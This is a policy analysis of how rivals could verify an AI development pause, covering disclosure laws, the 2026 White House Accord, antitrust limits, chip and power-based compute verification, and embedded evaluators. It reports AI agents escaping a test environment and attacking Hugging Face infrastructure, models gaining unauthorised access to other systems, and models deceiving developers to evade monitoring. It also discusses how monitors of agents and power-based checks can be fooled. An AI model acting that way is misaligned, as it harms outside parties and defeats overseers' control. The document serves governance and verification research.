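No law now in force requires a developer to disclose that it has paused. Developers have to report when they cross a computing threshold, release a model, assess a risk or have an incident, and cancelling a planned run is none of these. Executive Order 14110 came closest to covering a pause, since a company that dropped a planned run would have had to remove it from its next report, but only the government would have known.

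The EU's notification is the only duty in the table that now applies directly to training. Once notified, the Commission can no longer claim it did not know, but rivals still can until the Commission updates its list. The duty also has only one threshold, so once a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can make the training run ten times larger without crossing another.

Internal use is harder for disclosure laws to cover. A recital in the AI Act (part of the explanatory text before its articles) suggests that a developer has not placed a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that a company used only to speed up its own research might fit that description, and many of the Act's duties would then not apply. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly, but it has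 developers send the details to an office that keeps them confidential.

Rivals therefore learn most about a model at its release, when the information is least useful because they can try the model themselves. Suppose a developer trains a model for four months and then uses it internally for three months before releasing it. A rival that relies on SB 53's public report will hear of the model seven months after training began. A report published at release does not shorten the delay that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, tempts a company to race in secret.

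Some American policy researchers want the law to reach further into companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, point out that disclosure rules miss most information about how far companies have automated their own AI research. They describe two bills in Congress that would cover models in internal use:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish how they use risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model internally. They would also send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
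- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including one that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

The second condition is unusual because it concerns what a model can do before anyone outside has used it. But under both bills, the most sensitive reports would go to government, so rivals would learn little from them unless officials shared some of the contents.

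Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish more about the science of AI progress, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described how it had built GPT-3. They would leave this voluntary and reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. They think leading companies already know most of the industry-wide technical facts, so publishing them would have little effect on the race. That seems plausible for general trends, but less so for the size and date of a company's next training run, which its rivals do not know.

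### Late reports and disputed compliance

Before these laws took effect, developers had a mixed record of publishing safety documentation. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a comparable safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later.

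SB 53 now requires the report on a new frontier model by the day of its release. Judging by Google's and OpenAI's explanations, disputes are still likely over whether a model is too small to count or is only a minor revision of an earlier one.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

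The Midas Project could make its accusation because the framework and the safety report were both public. If OpenAI had filed them confidentially, only officials could have compared them. The case also shows the limits of a public framework, since a company that writes its own rules can say afterwards what it meant by them.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. The fine alone would hardly deter a developer that expected to gain months on its rivals by hiding a risk, though the developer might worry more about its reputation. The EU's penalties are much larger, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose them on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026,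 so they have little track record.

Serious incidents may also fall outside the reporting rules. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include a loss of control that causes death or injury. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July attack met those conditions.

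Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has acknowledged four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI have described incidents of their own. Outsiders cannot tell from these admissions how many incidents the companies have not disclosed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team test whether those controls work, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them independently. A committee of independent directors would oversee the arrangement.

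The accord covers training, unlike most of the statutes. But according to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, not to the government or the public. A company could therefore find a serious problem during training and comply with the accord without its rivals learning of it.

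Six leaders publicly signed one short document, and each can count on the others to know what it contains. The signing made it common knowledge only that they had promised. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, so a signatory that ignores it risks only its reputation.

Some powerful companies also stayed out of the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A signatory that would hold back only if every serious competitor did too cannot get that assurance from the six signatures.

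The accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under very different standards. Even published results would be less useful to a rival, who would not know whether "passed" meant the same thing at both companies. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could solve the problem.

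Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 to set dates. Reuters quotes the White House's statement on the meeting, as does *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
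| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because a company either has an external auditor on 31 December or does not. But the companies agreed to announce only the roadmap. They can hire auditors and hold board meetings in private, so a rival may not learn that a company has missed a deadline.

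The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably apply. This gives the auditors time to comment on the standards, but the first deadline can pass before anyone has audited anything. For now, the accord prevents a company from claiming that it did not know the others had promised, but the company can still say, almost as credibly as before, that it could not check whether they kept their promises.

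### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Antitrust law makes it risky for two chief executives to talk directly, though a phone call might quickly settle what filings and registers leave uncertain. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts automatically treat some agreements as illegal, including those between competitors to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

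Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less capable models or to produce them more slowly. If the court saw nothing else in the agreement, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. The firm contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement is much easier to defend, but it gives neither company any assurance about the other's pace.

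Exchanging information carries a smaller antitrust risk. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to it, but they can also treat an exchange of future plans as evidence of a secret agreement. In an assurance game, a developer most needs facts such as when its rival will start its next large training run, and antitrust lawyers worry about companies sharing facts of this kind.

A company that pauses by itself has not made an agreement, and neither has a rival that sees the pause and independently decides to follow. But the company's public statements can still lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its competitor to collude, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out the terms on which the company would stop a price war. Valassis settled the case.

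"We have paused until January" is therefore legally safer than "We will pause if our rivals do," but the conditional statement can be more useful to a rival because it reveals that the speaker is playing an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Existing antitrust exceptions give only partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture can avoid triple damages, and courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

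Another possible route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose. Whether slowing AI development counts as national defence is debatable.

In his September essay, Amodei called for government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions, and Holland & Knight also thinks companies may need new legislation. Congress wrote a narrow antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that told each other about cyber threats but did not let them fix prices or divide up markets. A similar law for AI could let developers exchange the dates of pauses and the evidence for them, while keeping prices,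 customers and product plans under the ordinary rules.

The main objection to such an exemption is that leading companies could use safety as a cover for avoiding competition. A pause that protected the public would also shield their profits from cheaper or better models. If the government collected the evidence and published the result, this danger would be smaller because the companies would not need to negotiate with each other.

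Antitrust law gives a developer a good reason not to sign a private agreement to slow down, but a much weaker reason for secrecy. A company can publish its risk assessments, admit outside evaluators or announce its own pause without needing competitors to agree.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to start a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, according to both sides' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese statement put it in November.

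According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to use the direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Developers in either country would not learn from these measures that a rival in the other had paused unless the governments chose to tell them.

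Basic details of the line were still unsettled in mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking what counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash would each require different officials.

The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on possible uses for a hotline. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, for example, Washington would need to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered one would give the same assurance. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate and expected the same denial either way, the call should not change its estimate. The hotline would help more if the two sides agreed in advance on which records each would show the other.

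The channel may still be useful without such evidence. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America considers shared monitoring of incidents an important starting point, according to ThePrint. A government that hears of an incident within an hour can at least begin investigating before it decides how to respond.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed AI should never take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that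 agreement. Officials who were not in the room therefore have no common text to rely on.

The dialogue was due to meet on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, which also describes a September session led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether the November session took place. If it did, the two governments have not shared the result with developers, though it might have changed what they expect of each other.

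## Checking a declared training run

Suppose developer A says that it finished a training run in November and has started no others since. Its rival, B, needs to check that the November run used the data, code and amount of computing that A stated, and that there were no other runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems: whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

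It is easier to check that A described a declared run correctly than to check that A declared every run, because A can keep records of a declared run and let someone repeat parts of it. If A denies a run, B has nothing to repeat, so B has to account for everything A's computers did during the period and find out whether A has computers it did not mention. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that even if developers published full records of their training runs, they could still have undisclosed ones.

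Checking a pause depends mainly on completeness, because an accurate account of the November run is of little use to B if A secretly started another in December. Correctness matters too. A's processors will probably be busy serving customers during the pause, and A could label a training job as customer service, so to show that it trained nothing, A has to show what the processors were actually doing.

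Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. An inspector must establish that A's computers did the work A declared, that this work complied with the rules, that A's known data centres did nothing else, and that A has no hidden ones. The scheme is only about as reliable as the task the inspector does worst, because a developer that wants to cheat will exploit that one.

### Shavit's scheme

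Shavit proposed a five-step method for governments to check that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run.

1. A directory records who owns each high-end AI chip, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.
2. Each chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The chip keeps a hash of the snapshot, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the weights.
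3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, with the data, code, settings and a series of saved versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint they find, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and show which declared run it came from.
5. Inspectors re-run sampled parts of that run. They start from one saved version of the weights, repeat the training steps in the transcript, and see whether they arrive at the next saved version.

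Inspectors repeat only samples of the training run because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. They do this on a computing cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer's data and weights do not leak. They also have to allow for small differences in the results, since two computers can round numbers differently and end up with slightly different weights.

The fingerprints link the chips to the transcript. A chip that worked on an undeclared run holds a fingerprint that A cannot match to any declared run. Without the fingerprints, A could present a flawless transcript of a permitted run and not disclose what half its chips had been doing.

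### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 1% of A's chips worked on an undeclared run, and inspecting any one of them would reveal it. The chance that a randomly chosen chip reveals nothing is 0.99. The chance that 300 chips all reveal nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 inspections find at least one of the chips with a probability of about 95%. In general, if the undeclared run used a share *f* of the chips, *n* inspections find it with probability

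1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of chips in the undeclared run | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of chips hardly matters if it is large. Three hundred inspections work as well for a million chips as for 100,000 if the undeclared run used 1% of the chips in each case.

In the assurance game, B needs fewer inspections. If it starts 50% sure of the pause, and a secret run would use 1% of the chips, 194 inspections that find nothing raise its confidence to the 7/8 it needs.

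The calculation holds only if inspectors choose the chips at random and A cannot swap or wipe a chip after learning that it was chosen. The firmware must also be secure, its records must cover the whole period, and inspecting a chip used in the run must be certain to reveal the run. If that inspection has only a 50% chance of revealing it, inspectors need 598 inspections instead of 299 for a 95% chance of detection.

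The most demanding assumption is that the directory lists every chip. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is cheating, and a 20% chance that A, if cheating, is using unlisted chips. Even if inspectors examined every listed chip and found nothing, B's confidence in the pause would rise only to 83%, still below 7/8. More inspections of the same chips could not raise it further.

Larger forbidden runs are also easier to find, because they occupy more chips. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so A would need about 69,000 of them to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP during a six-week pause. If A had 100,000 in total, three random inspections would have a 97% chance of finding the run. If A used only 1,000 of those chips, inspectors would need hundreds of checks to catch the run, but it could reach only about 1.5 × 10²⁴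 FLOP in six weeks. Sampling therefore works best against large runs, which are the ones a pause in frontier pretraining is meant to prevent.

### Proving what a model learned from

A dishonest developer could also forge a transcript by leaving out forbidden data it trained on or by inventing a plausible history for the finished weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector of which data produced a set of weights. It proposes two checks that work with most current ways of training large models.

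The first concerns randomness. Training normally begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called a seed determines both. If A could choose the seed afterwards, it could look for one that made a false training history pass the inspector's check. A therefore has to commit to a seed before training starts, in a way the inspector can verify later.

The second relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts examples it has just trained on better than similar ones it has not seen. An inspector can test a saved version of the weights on the data that A says it used immediately before saving them. If the model does no better on that data than on other data, A probably did not use it then.

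In experiments, these methods detected a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from earlier research on proving that training took place. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake would look for new attacks. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still considered it an open problem to detect code and data designed to defeat partial re-running.

Such proofs concern correctness, but they could also make secret runs less useful. If A had to provide a valid transcript for every model it released, it could not easily sell a model trained during a supposed pause. It could still use the model internally, for instance to speed up its research.

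*Trusting What You Cannot See*, a 2026 proposal for auditing proprietary AI, applies a similar method to fine-tuning (further training of a model on a smaller set of data). The provider divides the fine-tuning into blocks and records each one. A client then re-runs chosen blocks inside secure hardware and compares the results with the record. Because each block can be checked independently, several machines can share the work.

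### Accounting for the rest of the computing

Inspectors can check that a declaration is complete using a method that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the developer then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

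Suppose A has 100,000 chips during a six-week pause, or 4.2 million chip-days. Inspectors confirm that 3.9 million of these went to serving customers and that another 0.2 million were idle. The remaining 0.1 million could supply about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspectors can therefore rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a run 3% of that size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce that limit in this example, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of A's chip-days.

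Most of the difficulty lies in confirming the 3.9 million chip-days of customer service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of whether a provider's answers came from the model it declared. The inspector runs that model on a sample of the same prompts, with the same settings and seed, and measures how far the results differ from the provider's. Numerical noise causes some differences, but if the results differ more than noise would explain, the provider probably used another model or other settings.

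Such a test shows where the answers came from, but not how much computing they took. If A says a job occupied 100 chips when it needed only 80, A could use the other 20 for secret work. An inspector therefore also needs a good estimate of how efficiently A could have done the job, and Baker and colleagues list making that estimate as another open problem.

**Power meters** can miss secret computing, though they seem to offer a simpler check because computing uses electricity and a meter reveals nothing directly about a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls how much energy each operation takes through its choice of number formats, clock speeds and even the numbers it multiplies. Suppose A declares 100 units of work that would normally use 100 units of energy. If A finds a way to do the work with 80, it can use the other 20 for a secret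 job without changing the total. The meter also cannot confirm that A did the declared work at all.

Inspectors could look at the pattern of power use as well as the total, since training alternates between computing and communication in a recognisable rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether three methods of recognising this rhythm could be fooled. All three mistook five kinds of non-training work for training in at least 97% of recordings. One of the five was a decoy that carried out the steps of training and discarded the result. Two of the methods also often missed asynchronous training, in which chips work out of step. They recognised it in only 59% and 47% of recordings, although the third method always did.

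Missed training is the worse failure for B, because it could lead B to pause alone. False alarms also matter, because if A ran decoys all the time, B could no longer learn anything from an alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that classifying workloads from a cloud provider's records can be accurate when customers cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

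**Limits on connections** would make large runs impractical instead of detecting them. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a customer's question produces only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently work together on one large run. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not need to see A's code.

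**Network taps** would record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that fingerprints all the traffic and sends the inspector only the fingerprints, while A stores the traffic. The inspector can later pick fingerprints at random and require A to submit the matching data to a sealed facility, which compares it with A's declared work. If A has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

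These taps make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly prevent the work itself. During a pause, A could train a model, leave it in the data centre and collect it when the inspections end. Taps on the links between chips would help to close this gap.

All these methods apply to data centres that inspectors know about. To find others, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain, which has few manufacturers, instead of searching for secret buildings. If governments gave them access, inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. In future, chips might report their approximate location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. But someone who extracted a chip's private key, the secret code it uses to sign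 its reports, could make it appear to be anywhere.

### Six layers

No single method is reliable enough against a determined government, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to cover all four of the inspector's tasks, so that the others still work if one fails. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, they would have a 94% chance together.

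The layers may not fail independently, however. A government that had tampered with its chips might also have chosen loyal staff and coached them for interviews. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as only largely independent and do not claim to know how effective the human ones would be.

A secret training run is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 92% if 50 people know, but 40% if only 10 do. A large pretraining run needs many engineers, so it would be harder to hide than a small experiment. This may change as companies automate more of the work.

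In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack (2025) also considers verification workable and argues that investing in it now could make agreements possible later. Harack adds the idea of a "digital perimeter", a boundary around a computing cluster where equipment records all traffic that crosses it. Cankaya and colleagues' device is one attempt at such equipment.

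The methods differ greatly in what they reveal and how soon anyone could use them.

| Method | What it can establish | What inspectors see | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips a known data centre has | Buildings and equipment | Usable now, with access |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where the chips are | Approximate locations | Needs more secure chips |
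| Weight snapshots | Which models the chips worked on | Fingerprints, with samples checked confidentially | Needs secure firmware |
| Re-running samples | That declared training or customer service took place | Little, if a trusted cluster does the work | Small trials |
| Power meters | A rough limit on unexplained computing | Electricity use | Laboratory tests, which decoys have fooled |
| Network taps | That traffic matches the declared work | Fingerprints, with samples checked confidentially | Designs and small trials |
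| Limits on connections | That chips cannot efficiently join a large run | Cables and network equipment | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly any violation | Whatever staff reveal | Usable soon, with uncertain results |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expected that governments could bypass the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

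### Trials in 2026

Some of that research is under way. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing is running tests on racks of H100 servers.

An independent, government-funded institute will try to defeat the equipment in Lucid's project by faking power readings, forging the chips' security reports, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that the company does not review the test plan in advance and that the results will be published even if they are negative. Both accounts come from companies that hope to supply the technology, so the institute's results will be better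 evidence than either.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be a useful advance, but a 10% error across 100,000 chips is equivalent to the output of 10,000 chips. In six weeks, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the amount that triggers the EU's notification duty. Inspectors would have to combine the power readings with other evidence to rule out a run of that size.

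Other trials are smaller still. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current of one H200 chip, including periods when training was hidden within work declared as serving customers. That disguise matters most for a pause, but the trial covered a single chip, while a frontier data centre has many thousands and an operator who may be trying to mislead the inspector.

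The field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examined what the two governments could learn from their past cooperation. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that could confirm a pause across all of a leading developer's computers.

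### Inspections that reveal too much

Better technology may not be enough, because A may refuse to let inspectors use it. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. An inspection must reveal enough to show whether a country is complying, but what it reveals may also help an enemy attack. If no inspection can show compliance without also helping an enemy, two countries may keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

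The same thing can happen in the assurance game. A joint pause is worth 2 points more to A than a joint race, so A will accept an inspection only if the secrets it would lose are worth less than 2 points to it. If every inspection thorough enough to convince B would reveal secrets worth 3 points to A, A will refuse and both will race.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when inspectors must also confirm that A had no other training runs. They need to see a declared run's records to check it, but to rule out other runs they may have to examine everything else A's chips did, including unreleased research and private conversations with customers.

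But some of the evidence is not very sensitive. Baker and colleagues think developers have less to fear from revealing how many chips they own than from revealing what they do with them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A complete shutdown would also be much easier to verify than a pause in training alone. If A switched off most of its chips, cameras and power meters could confirm it without revealing anything about A's models. But A would lose the revenue from the customers those chips served.

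**Secure hardware** is one way to protect the remaining secrets. Some AI chips offer Confidential Computing, in which two parties submit encrypted data to a program that both have approved. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data, and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break current versions, and a government may not trust chips that its rival designed. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their device so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Each side can observe the signals it needs through passive optical splitters, which copy light without processing it.

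**Zero-knowledge proofs** prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, A could prove that it had trained a model with the declared code and data without showing anyone the code, the data or the model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so it isn't feasible for a whole frontier run at present. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends checking random samples in a facility with no connection to the outside world, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

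**Neutral inspectors** could examine the evidence on behalf of both sides, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programmes. A may worry that an inspector will leak its secrets or work for B. The sealed facility reduces that risk, because it can examine a lot of data and release only a "pass" or a "fail". A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 16 trillion bits at the commonly used 16-bit precision. The two sides would still have to agree on who builds and guards the facility.

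These protections could reduce A's loss from an inspection from 3 points to below 2, which would be enough for A to accept it, even if they don't keep every secret. A may still refuse if it fears a rare but disastrous leak, such as the theft of its best model, more than it values the pause.

### What counting computing misses

All these methods measure what chips do, but a developer can make progress with very little extra computing by finding better algorithms, which let a run of the same size produce a more capable model. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and, after three years, match a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on computing can prevent a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while society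 prepares for them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would go further and restrict some AI research. That would be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because a few people with a small number of chips can develop a new idea. It would also be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to examine what researchers study as well as what their computers do.

Inspectors looking for huge training runs may also miss post-training, which takes far less computing than pretraining. The work may look like answering customers' queries, because some methods have the model generate many answers and then train it on the best ones. Inspectors could lower the amount of computing that triggers a check, but they would then have to account for much smaller amounts of computing and examine many more harmless projects.

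Internal deployment does not have to involve training. If A uses an existing model to help build its successor, inspectors could correctly report that A's chips are only running a model it declared. B would then have proof that A had paused pretraining, even though A was still preparing to move faster when the pause ended.

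## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Someone who can read a developer's internal documents and question its researchers is more likely than a chip inspector to find out whether the developer is using an existing model to prepare the next one. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let embedded evaluators into their companies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

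Rivals do not get this access and have to rely on what the evaluator publishes, usually after the company has had a chance to remove parts of it.

### From access to publication

Suppose developer A says that it has paused, and admits an evaluator who will report on whether this is true.

At first, only the evaluator learns anything new about A. Rivals know at most that an evaluation is under way, and the evaluator's report will lack anything A withholds. At Anthropic, staff can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. But customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design) are off limits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may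 also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the stakes are high enough. An evaluator can see whether a training run has started without knowing the model's architecture, but might need to know it to explain why a model suddenly improved.

The evaluator then shows its conclusion to A, which can correct any faults the evaluator found. A's rivals still know nothing about those faults.

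Next, A may redact the report. Readers cannot see what A has removed, so it matters whether the evaluator can tell them that something is missing. Suppose rivals think there is a 50% chance that A has paused, and that if it has not, the evaluator has a 90% chance of finding out. If A could delete that finding without a trace, the report would look the same whether or not A had paused, and the rivals' estimate would stay at 50%.

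Now suppose the evaluator must warn readers whenever a redaction affects the conclusion. A needs such a redaction to protect a trade secret one time in five, whether or not it has paused. A report without a warning then raises the rivals' confidence to 91%, which is above the 7/8 they need in the assurance game. A report with a warning lowers it to 18%. The right to disclose redactions can therefore make an evaluator's approval useful, even though readers never see the redacted evidence.

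Finally, the evaluator publishes the report. If it gets enough attention, each rival can assume that the others have read it too, and the conclusion becomes close to common knowledge. The evidence that A removed remains private.

### The arrangements of 2026

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

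OpenAI began with a pilot in which the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and one of the assessors, Apollo Research, published.

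The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Announced 15 October | 21 July to 11 August; reported 22 October | Four months, under the November agreement |
| **Staff** | Six | Two | Six |
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and company practices | The monitoring of internal agents | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
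| **What the company may redact** | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| **Can the evaluator disclose redactions?** | Yes, and say whether they were justified | No | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.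 Rivals should give less weight to a favourable report from the lowest tier, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

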